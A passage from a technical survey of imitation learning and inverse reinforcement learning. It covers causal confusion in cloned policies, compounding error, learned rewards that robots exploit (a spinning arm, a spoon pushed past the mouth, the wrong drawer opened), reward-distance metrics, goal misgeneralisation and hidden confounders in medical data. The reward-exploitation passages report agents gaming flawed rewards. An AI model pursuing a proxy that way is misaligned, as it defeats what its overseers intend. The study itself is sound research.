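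De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the learner's input included the previous action, either as a number or as a symbol on the screen. The cloned policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly with or without this information. But policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra information improved the predictions but made the play worse.

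They point to the same pattern in earlier work by Wang and colleagues on a realistic driving simulator. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

A learner can't tell from correlations in the recordings which variable is the distractor. In MountainCar, the distractor shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's action, while the two variables the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. A standard statistical test for causes checks whether a variable still adds information about the action once the past is known. None of the three added more than 0.03 bits, because the car's previous state and action determine where it is now. So the test would discard the real causes along with the distractor.

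### Searching for the real causes

De Haan and colleagues therefore use interventions. With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They describe each set by a vector $G$ of ones and zeros and train a single network to act under all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\, G]).$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets every variable outside the set to zero, and the second input, $G$, identifies the missing variables. Because $G is drawn at random during training, the network learns one policy for each hypothesis about which variables the expert uses.

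The learner then chooses among these policies using either expert queries or trial runs. With expert queries, it runs a mixture of the policies, finds the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. For the car, such a state might have a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off. The learner keeps the set of variables that best predicts the expert's answers. With trial runs, it drives using different sets of variables and records the total reward of each run. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable adds to the reward. This keeps the search small. Pong has 30 variables after image compression, which gives more than a billion possible sets but only 30 regression weights.

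Trial runs closed most of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and the search found the right variables. In Pong and UpNDown, the search using trial runs matched a policy trained on the same compressed images without the previous action. Expert queries also helped in MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. Expert queries didn't help in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

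The more successful method is awkward to use for inferring rewards because it needs someone to score each finished run, and a reliable score is part of what IRL is supposed to provide. The method also works best when each variable describes one separate thing. Mixing the MountainCar variables together lowered the score after expert queries from −140 to −165. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that the demonstrations used simplified environments with a deliberately added distractor.

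### Compounding error as a rival explanation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that cloned policies rely too much on previous actions, but they blame limited data or an unsuitable network, together with feedback, rather than a causal problem. With feedback, one mistaken press of the brake changes the next input, which makes another press more likely. The learner can see every relevant variable in de Haan's benchmarks, so there is no hidden confounder. Cloning would learn the right policy given unlimited demonstrations that cover every state and a network flexible enough to represent the expert.

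When a policy's mistakes affect its later inputs, they can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's states and runs for $T$ steps. It would make about $T\epsilon$ mistakes if they had no effect on later inputs, but with this feedback the worst-case bound is $T^2\epsilon$. For an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the feedback could increase the number of mistakes from about one to 100, or one at every step.

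Spencer and colleagues tested plain cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each. It scored 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 4,487. Its weakest result was on the ant task, where it reached 80% of the expert's score. They also report getting reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan, had found cloning weak. This is good evidence that some of the original failures came from poor training. However, the seven tasks were the ordinary versions, without the previous action added to the input.

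Their own remedy needs no further help from the expert. The learner runs its policy in a simulator, sees which states it reaches, and gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. This works if the expert visited all of those states at least occasionally.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes good predictions on held-out data followed by poor driving as typical of causal confusion, but compounding error also produces this pattern. The robot's first decision in a new scene is more useful for telling the two apart. In the box example, the robot makes only one decision and chooses wrongly, with no earlier mistake for feedback to amplify. A policy that starts well and then drifts is more likely to suffer from compounding error.

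A second test is to collect more demonstrations of the same kind. This should reduce an error caused by limited data, but it wouldn't change the box learner's 1-to-2 weights. A third test is to change the suspected feature directly and see whether the action changes. Pfrommer and colleagues do something similar by setting the system's starting state, which helps their algorithm identify observations it can safely hide from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides an observation that the expert uses.

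The brake light fits both explanations, because the recordings almost always pair it with braking and the car's own actions switch it on. Spencer's explanation seems better for de Haan's benchmarks, where the distractor was the previous action and the demonstrations contained at least some changes of action. But it doesn't remove the problem in the box example, because the guarantee for cloning requires demonstrations that cover every state, and none includes a large blue box. Spencer and colleagues also accept that a truly hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data.

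### Does inferring a reward help?

An IRL system can misidentify what causes the reward, whereas a clone makes this kind of mistake about the expert's actions. The difference matters because IRL usually compares the expert's behaviour with trajectories the robot could produce. In some of these, the robot brakes on an empty road, with the brake light on and no pedestrian nearby, which the expert rarely does. If the features include the distance to pedestrians, a reward for the brake light predicts too much braking when no pedestrians are nearby, and the maximum-entropy gradient corrects the reward.

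De Haan and colleagues found some support for this with GAIL, which does not keep a reward function but, like IRL, compares the expert's behaviour with the learner's own runs. Adding the previous action to the learner's input in Hopper made no significant difference to GAIL's training. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, while their targeted search needed tens, and GAIL did no better than chance on the Atari games.

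*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains why training a learner on its own runs helps. In one test, an expert knows which of five levers is correct, while the learner sees only noisy feedback after each pull. A clone starts with a random pull and then treats that pull as if the expert had chosen it. In some settings it keeps pulling the same lever and is right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps. A learner trained on its own runs relies on the feedback rather than treating its own pulls as evidence about the right lever, and it matched the expert in every setting where the feedback was informative.

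But the robot's own runs break only the correlations that its actions can change. No movement of the arm produces a large blue box. In the training scenes, every trajectory that ends with a red box also ends with a large one, so comparing trajectories can't separate the two features. The learner still divides the weight between them according to scale.

The same thing happened when the relevant feature was a real object instead of a colour. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), robots learned from corrections to the arm's movements near a laptop and a cup. At first, every model treated the area where the laptop and cup had started as the relevant feature, instead of the laptop itself. One model learned approximately the right feature after the training data included examples in which the laptop had moved.

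Adversarial training can even increase the reliance on distractors. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this in GAIL's discriminator. At first, the discriminator can recognise the learner by its clumsy behaviour. As the learner improves, this difference shrinks, and the discriminator depends more on irrelevant ones, such as lighting or the starting positions of objects. The learner often can't change these, so the reward becomes uninformative and its performance gets worse. AIRL uses a similar discriminator and could face the same problem. (Pooling demonstrations from several experts can add further spurious correlations, as *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) points out.)

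A simulated robot trained with GAIL could lift a block but failed when two irrelevant blocks were added to the scene. Żołna and colleagues warn that stronger regularisation, such as a larger penalty on weights, can worsen the problem if the distractor is easier to use than the right feature. The two-box learner shows why, since a strong penalty also made it ignore counterexamples.

One solution is to give the discriminator pairs of images that differ only in irrelevant ways, and to penalise it for telling them apart. The first frames of each run can be used for this, because the robot hasn't started the task yet. With this change, the robot matched human demonstrators on four manipulation tasks. The designer still has to know which images contain no useful information about the task.

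### The same problem in current robots

Newer robot policies use much larger networks but still copy demonstrations and confuse features. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other. Six irrelevant cubes sat in fixed positions throughout training. The robot succeeded in 89% of runs with these cubes present but in only 23% without them, although removing them arguably made the task easier.

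Causal-ACT applies de Haan's search to the image features of a modern policy, and it raised success in scenes without the extra cubes to 82%. Part of this gain came from training with random masks, because even a randomly chosen mask achieved 48%. Varying the number, colour and position of the irrelevant cubes during training achieved 91% when the training scenes often contained only a few cubes, but only 34% when they always contained six. Variation helps most if the designer can guess what the new scene will look like.

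*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found causal confusion on a real robot arm that had to take a book from a shelf. The arm should pull the book out horizontally if nothing is on top of it, and vertically if another book is. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but the background was white more often in the horizontal pulls. Against a white background, the trained policy succeeded in only 44% of runs. It often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, and that book fell.

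CUPID estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's later successes and failures. It calculates how giving a demonstration more weight in training would change the robot's actions in 25 test runs, and counts those changes as good or bad according to each run's outcome. Removing the harmful demonstrations, mostly horizontal pulls against a white background, raised success to 84%. Each percentage comes from only 25 runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The method also depended on an imperfect correlation between background colour and pull direction. If every horizontal pull had been against white and every vertical pull against another colour, no selection of demonstrations could have separated the two.

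Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can make the same mistake. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on two groups of simulated tasks, one filmed only from the left and the other only from the right. When they swapped the camera positions, the model never completed the task it was told to do. Instead, it did a task from the group associated with the camera angle at a rate of 0.73, because it had learned to use the viewpoint in place of the instruction.

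A method called DILL first trains an encoder on recordings altered to show the same movement from different viewpoints or against different backgrounds. The encoder learns to separate what stays the same from what changes, and the robot then learns to predict the stable part of what will happen next. With the cameras swapped, success rose to 0.58 and the rate of wrong-group tasks fell to 0.05. Predicting the future without this separation produced no successes. On a real robot, the share of runs that followed the instruction rose from 29.7% to 80.2%.

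The altered recordings contain combinations of features that the original demonstrations lacked. In a separate test with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, DILL succeeded in 69.1% of runs, while a simpler model trained on the same altered recordings succeeded in 38.2%, so the extra images don't explain the whole improvement. DILL did worse than the strongest competing models under the original conditions, succeeding in 81.6% of runs while they exceeded 95%. Kim and colleagues note that a background can be irrelevant in one task and useful in another, and that their method doesn't address confusion about starting positions, object layouts or a demonstrator's style.

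## How optimising a learned reward exposes its errors

Researchers changed the scene in the tests with coloured cubes and swapped cameras. Optimising a learned reward can take a policy to unfamiliar situations even when the scene stays the same, as with the robot that held the mug at the far end of its reach. If the learned reward is too high in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, optimisation pushes the policy towards that situation.

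Suppose a robot should bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Let $y$ be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the head, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward is $-|y|$, but the learner infers $y$. The two rewards are equal in front of the face, but twenty centimetres past the mouth the true reward is −20 and the learned one is +20.

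A test on recorded data would barely reveal this error. Suppose 3% of the recorded positions lie behind the head, at the same range of distances as those in front. The learned reward then ranks two randomly drawn positions correctly whenever both are in front, half the time when they are on opposite sides, and never when both are behind. Its accuracy is $0.97^2 + 0.97 \times 0.03 = 0.97$. But the policy that maximises this reward pushes the spoon as far behind the patient's head as the arm can reach.

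Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out data well, but a policy that optimises it performs poorly under the true reward. They found this error in a simulated feeding robot.

### Accurate rewards, failed policies

Their three main tasks were moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on a known true reward and recorded it while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories of very mixed quality, which form 52,326 pairs. A program used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. They then trained a neural network to learn a reward from the labels, and trained a new policy on that learned reward for a million steps.

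| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed policy a higher score than the good policy trained on the true reward, so weak optimisation does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the failed policy 277 and the good policy 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129.

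The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked a recorded trajectory with a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored folding and spinning above both. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. Both the scratching robot and the feeding robot had a version of the signed-distance error, because most recorded trajectories approached the person from one side.

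When the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 0.057 to 0.603, but success at scratching rose only from 0 to 0.013. The data grew less than these counts suggest, because the 67-fold increase in comparisons came from only eight times as many trajectories. In a fourth task, the running half-cheetah, the reward learned from the two larger datasets scored the expert's policy about as high as the new policy or higher, so weak optimisation probably caused the remaining shortfall. Tien and colleagues attribute this exception to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the learner received as an input.

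### What made the errors worse

The true reward for the reaching task depends on the distance to the target and on effort. The learner's input also included distractor features such as joint angles and speeds, and the more of these the researchers left in, the worse the policy did. Speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This error was harmless at the recorded speeds, but the policy could move fast enough for it to dominate the reward. If the weight were 0.01, for example, a speed of 5 would add only 0.05 to the reward, but a speed of 500 would add 5.

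Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the position of the spoon relative to the mouth is a causal feature, and the learner was wrong about how the reward depends on it. Hwang and colleagues use reasons attached to preferences to reduce causal confusion, but these reasons might identify the right feature without correcting how the learned reward depends on it.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks around a similar problem. In some, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal, and the water ripples whenever the agent moves. The recorded agents often walk straight to the goal and stop, so calm water predicts success, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. The main difference between good and bad results was how often, over five training runs, the learned reward favoured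 the spurious goal. (Choosing informative comparisons did not reliably help by itself. A method that also sorted the chosen trajectories into one complete ranking learned the spurious goal less often.)

Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model and so sometimes labels the worse trajectory as better. Although fewer than 3% of these labels were wrong, and the learned reward was at least as accurate on test data as one learned from a perfect judge, the resulting policy was far worse. In general, validation accuracy did not reliably predict how good a policy would be. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that were learned from less data.

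The largest effect came from hiding the food. When the reward learner couldn't observe the food particles, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success was 0.040. With the particles visible, it was 0.973. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs without seeing the particles, so the task didn't require that information, but learning the reward did. (The 0.973 is well above the 0.603 in the main experiment, possibly because of a larger reward network.)

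Larger reward networks steadily improved the policy only in the feeding task, and only with the full set of comparisons. In the reaching task, performance rose with network size, then fell below that of the smallest network. With few comparisons, larger networks did worse.

The scratching task still failed with more data, larger networks, perfect labels and no distractors. A successful scratch requires contact near the itch, at some distance from the previous contact, without too much force. The network's input contained all the information needed to detect a successful scratch, but the network did not learn to combine it. When Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a successful scratch had just occurred, performance improved greatly.

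### Keeping the policy close to the data

The trouble may start when a policy leaves the training data, but penalising policies for leaving made them even worse in experiments by Tien and colleagues. They trained a discriminator to distinguish the recorded situations from those a policy visits, and used its output to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They then subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward, trying multiples from 0.01 to 10.

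They attribute this to the discriminator being a learned function with errors of its own, which the policy could also exploit. They did not update the discriminator during policy training, and they expect that other versions of the penalty could work. They also added comparisons involving the policy's latest runs over 50 rounds, but the rewards still predicted the labels well and the policies still performed poorly.

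Even a perfect penalty can't remove an error in familiar behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied Robometer, a reward model that scores videos of a robot against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer, but before the new training it sometimes opened the upper one. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ for departing from the initial policy, the best new policy multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a factor that depends on its reward:

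$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

Initially, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of runs, opened the wrong one in 14.1%, and failed in some other way in the remaining 68.7%. Suppose the reward for opening either drawer is $\lambda$ higher than for the other failures. Optimising it multiplies the probability of each drawer outcome by $e$, and rescaling the three probabilities to sum to 1 gives 30.4%, 24.9% and 44.7%. The success rate rises by 13 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 11, even though the reward is no higher for the wrong drawer than for the right one.

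Training on the learned reward raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's signal of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

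Robometer would have done well in a check beforehand, because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it did so only 54% of the time, little better than chance, but these made up just 17% of failures and hardly affected the average. Luo and colleagues removed the effect by rescoring each run on images edited to return the objects not named in the instruction to their starting positions. This requires the system to know which objects the instruction names.

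*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) used the same reward model to try to improve a real robot's policy, but success at stacking cups fell from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked in the scene, and the model scored the task as about half done before the robot moved anything. Adapting the model with examples of failed attempts raised average success over three tasks from 40% to between 60% and 73%, depending on the source of the failures. Each result comes from only 20 trials per task. People also labelled each training run as a success or a failure, so the robot did not depend on the learned reward alone.

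### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training a policy is a slow way to test a reward, and a good result can be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, while the learner infers A, C, B. The robot goes to A under either ranking. The mistake appears only when A is out of reach and the robot goes to C instead of B. The paper therefore proposes the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares rewards directly.

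EPIC first removes potential shaping, by replacing each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and an action drawn independently at random. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term. The expectation adds $-\gamma\Phi(s') + \Phi(s)$, which cancels it, and the terms that involve random states cancel one another. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

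$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.707 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards once on the states in the preference data and once on the states the policy visited during training.

| Learned reward | Distance on preference data | Distance during policy training |
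|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network looks better than the smaller one on the preference data but worse on the states from policy training, where its correlation with the true reward falls from 0.91 to zero. Noisy labels reverse the order in the same way, but the difference is slight, with all four correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. With the food hidden, the learned reward is nearly uncorrelated with the true one even on the preference data, so EPIC would have revealed the problem before any policy was trained.

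Gleave and colleagues constructed a maze reward, "Mirage", that equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random ones. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while one trained on the true reward scored −5.2. They prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose, but the limit is useful only if the chosen transitions adequately cover what the optimal policies for both rewards would do, which is hard to know before training those policies.

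Covering too many transitions causes a different problem. Because EPIC draws states independently, it also evaluates the learned reward on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, where the values are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which instead draws the next states from a model of the dynamics. In a reaching task, a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences scored 32.8, while one trained on a reward fitted to numerical labels scored 82.3. EPIC still placed the preference-based reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182, whereas DARD placed it further away, at 0.064 against 0.050.

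DARD works only if the dynamics stay roughly the same, so it is little help with the changes in dynamics that make potential shaping dangerous. It's also sensitive to noise when all the transitions available from a state have nearly equal rewards, as they do when a robot moves in very small steps.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines Standardised Reward Comparison metrics, the kind of distance that Skalse and Abate used to study wrong assumptions about the expert. Unlike EPIC and DARD, these metrics remove $S'$-redistribution as well as potential shaping. They depend on the dynamics, but an engineer can compute them with the dynamics of the environment where the robot will work.

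Write $J$ for a policy's average total under the true reward, and suppose training replaces policy $\pi_1$ with a policy $\pi_2$ that the learned reward scores at least as high. For some constant $U$, the loss in true reward satisfies

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d.$$

Here $d$ is the STARC distance, and the bracket is the range of results that policies can achieve. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such replacement loses a lot. EPIC has no lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the reward function, which can be large even when all policies perform about equally well.

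In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between the distance separating two rewards and the actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC metric, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In larger problems the distance has to be estimated, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. Ranking five hand-written rewards by estimated distance still gave the expected order.

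All three methods compare a learned reward with the true one, so they're mainly useful in benchmarks. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting those that agree. This could fail if the methods learned from the same data, because a signed-distance error could appear in all the learned rewards.

### Which results apply to inverse reinforcement learning

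In Tien's experiments, a program judged trajectories from an expert policy with random actions mixed in. The success rates show that failure is possible even when the learned reward has a test accuracy of 97%. They don't predict how often a real feeding robot would fail, because people make more systematic mistakes than the program did and real recordings have different gaps.

The learner also had preferences instead of demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL has a safeguard that preference learning on fixed data lacks, and the same safeguard would correct a reward for the brake light. If planning with the current reward moves the spoon behind the head, the average $y$ is higher than the expert's, so IRL lowers the weight on $y$. It can shift weight to the correct function, $|y|$, as long as the features also include it. IRL that plans with each new reward during training should therefore correct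 the signed-distance error, at least in the training environment.

Offline IRL, which learns only from existing recordings, can't try out its reward in this way. *CLARE* (2023) calls the resulting problem reward extrapolation error and adds lower-quality recordings to cover more situations. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) keeps its value estimates low outside the data. Offline IRL may need such measures even more than preference learning does, because Tien's data contained trajectories of every quality, while expert demonstrations contain few failures.

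Training a policy alongside the reward only partly protects against errors in the reward. Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial IRL in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used. The policies trained alongside the state-only and state-action rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards in the same maze scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards seem to have been reasonable along the original policies' paths but wrong in the places a new policy visits early in training. In the changed maze, the state-only reward gave a score of −22.7, so Gleave and colleagues did not reproduce the near-perfect transfer that Fu and colleagues had reported. This experiment is the most direct evidence here that optimisation exposes errors in rewards learned from demonstrations. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for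 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes IRL-style rewards among those that a policy can exploit in unfamiliar states.

The result with hidden food should carry over too, because no method can give weight to a variable missing from its input, although correlated variables may sometimes substitute for it. The difficulty with "scratched" probably applies whenever a neural network must build a complicated feature from simple measurements. The findings on mistaken labels are less certain to apply, because a clumsy demonstration differs from a wrong answer to a comparison.

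### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal even when it is trained on the correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity of rewards in IRL, since "reach the coin" and "go right" fit the original training levels equally well.

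This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, which excludes agents that break down in new conditions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent still followed it and collected repeated negative rewards, even though it could observe them.

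An engineer can tell the two failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. The agent that follows the wrong partner gets a low score, so the reward is right and the fault is in the policy. Tien's spinning arm gets a high score, so the fault is in the reward. More training in the new conditions could teach the first agent to stop following that partner, but would only make the arm better at spinning.

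## When the expert knew something the data leave out

Doctors write down only part of what they learn from examining and talking to their patients. A learner that infers a reward from medical records may therefore lack the fact that explains a decision, much as Tien's reward learner lacked the position of the food. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two treatments. Treatment A works best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B works best for everyone else. The doctors know each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the records don't include blood pressure.

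Ordinary IRL then has to treat all the patients as alike. To fit records in which 25% of patients received A and 75% received B, the maximum-entropy model sets the reward for B higher by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. This implies that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors' decisions are mistakes. Benac and colleagues point out that the doctors could just as well be right, and the data could be missing their reason for choosing A. The choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

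More records of the same kind won't help, because the inferred reward already predicts the split exactly. The figure of 1.1 also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong choice does. Suppose that giving B to a patient with low blood pressure does ten times as much harm as giving A to anyone else. Someone who couldn't measure blood pressure should then give everyone A, for an average harm of $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$ per patient, rather than B, for an average harm of $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$. But the doctors would make the same choices as before, so the learner would still infer that B is better.

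### When the mix of patients changes

A policy that maximises the inferred reward gives everyone B. A behavioural clone, or a policy that follows the maximum-entropy model, gives A to a random quarter of patients. The share of wrong treatments depends on how common low blood pressure is among the patients the policy treats.

| Patients with low blood pressure | Wrong treatments if everyone gets B | Wrong treatments if a random quarter gets A |
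|---|---|---|
| 25%, as in the records | 25% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |

The doctors would make no mistakes with these groups. The treatments work as they did before, and the variables in the learner's data may look the same, so the learner gets no warning.

Giving the learner a blood pressure monitor later may not solve the problem. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that, once deployed, can observe a variable that was missing from the demonstrations. If the learner knows that 25% of the recorded patients had low blood pressure, it can work out that these were the 25% who received A. If it doesn't know that share, the data fit equally well with the explanation that the 75% who received B had low blood pressure. The two explanations lead to opposite treatments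 for every patient.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such pairs of explanations exist whenever the hidden variable doesn't affect the dynamics, has at least as many values as there are actions, and may have changed by any amount in how often each value occurs. The best policy under one explanation can then be the worst possible under the other. If the hidden variable instead affects the dynamics but not the reward, a policy is optimal when it takes the same actions in the same states as often as the expert did, provided the demonstrations include every kind of case in which the policy will be used.

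They also tested imitation in a simulated recommender system, using 100 expert trajectories that left out the users' characteristics. The learner reached the optimal score when the mix of users stayed the same, but its score fell as the mix changed. When the mix was a mirror image of the original, the learner ended up with a catastrophic policy that still appeared optimal on its training measure. In simulated feeding, dressing, bathing and drinking tasks, the robot received the true reward as well as demonstrations, and the hidden variables included the patient's size, impairment and preferences. The demonstrations helped in these tasks even after a shift, and reweighting them to resemble the robot's own patients often helped more.

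### A test for when copying can work

A missing variable does not always matter. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact test for when it does. Its main example is a learner that copies drivers from drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the drivers also use.

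In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1, and a driver earns 1 for responding correctly to the combination of traffic and tail light, which the human driver always does. The light is on half the time regardless of traffic, but the footage doesn't show it, so drivers seem to accelerate at random, half the time. A clone that reproduces these frequencies exactly earns only 0.5 on average.

The test uses a causal diagram like the earlier one for the coffee mug. We delete the arrows that leave the action and look for any remaining path between the action and the reward, following arrows in either direction. Such a path, called a backdoor path, can make the action and the reward correlate even if the action has no effect. The learner can usually block the path by using a recorded variable on it as an input. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into.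 A collider already blocks the path, and using it as an input can open the path.

If some set of recorded inputs blocks every backdoor path, cloning the expert's response to those inputs earns the same reward as the expert in every world that fits the diagram. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee this for any policy, although Zhang and colleagues show that the particular probabilities in the data sometimes make imitation possible. On the motorway, the path "acceleration ← tail light → reward" stays open because the footage doesn't show the light. If the light affected the reward only by influencing drivers, this path would disappear and cloning would work.

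The blood pressure example fails the test in the same way. If the doctors had instead chosen whichever drug the ward had in stock, and the stock had no other effect on recovery, giving A to a random quarter of patients would have done exactly as well as the doctors.

Even a randomised trial would not let the learner match doctors who know the blood pressure. The trial would show that B is right for 75% of patients and A for 25%, so a policy that doesn't use blood pressure can be right at most 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case where the data fully determine the effect of every action, yet no policy available to the learner equals the expert's. The expert does better by choosing the right action for each case, which can't be worked out from average effects.

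### Several decisions in a row

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the test to sequences of decisions in 2021. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe and build on this sequential backdoor criterion in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The criterion tests each action in turn, assuming that the learner's policy already controls all later actions. An action passes if it no longer affects the reward, or if its inputs block every backdoor path to the reward.

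Suppose a doctor treats a patient on Monday and Tuesday. Each week the ward stocks only one of two drugs, which the records don't mention, and mixing the drugs is dangerous. The diagram has these arrows:

- stock → Monday's treatment, and stock → Tuesday's treatment;
- Monday's treatment → lab result → Tuesday's dose, which is part of Tuesday's treatment;
- Monday's treatment, the lab result and Tuesday's treatment → recovery.

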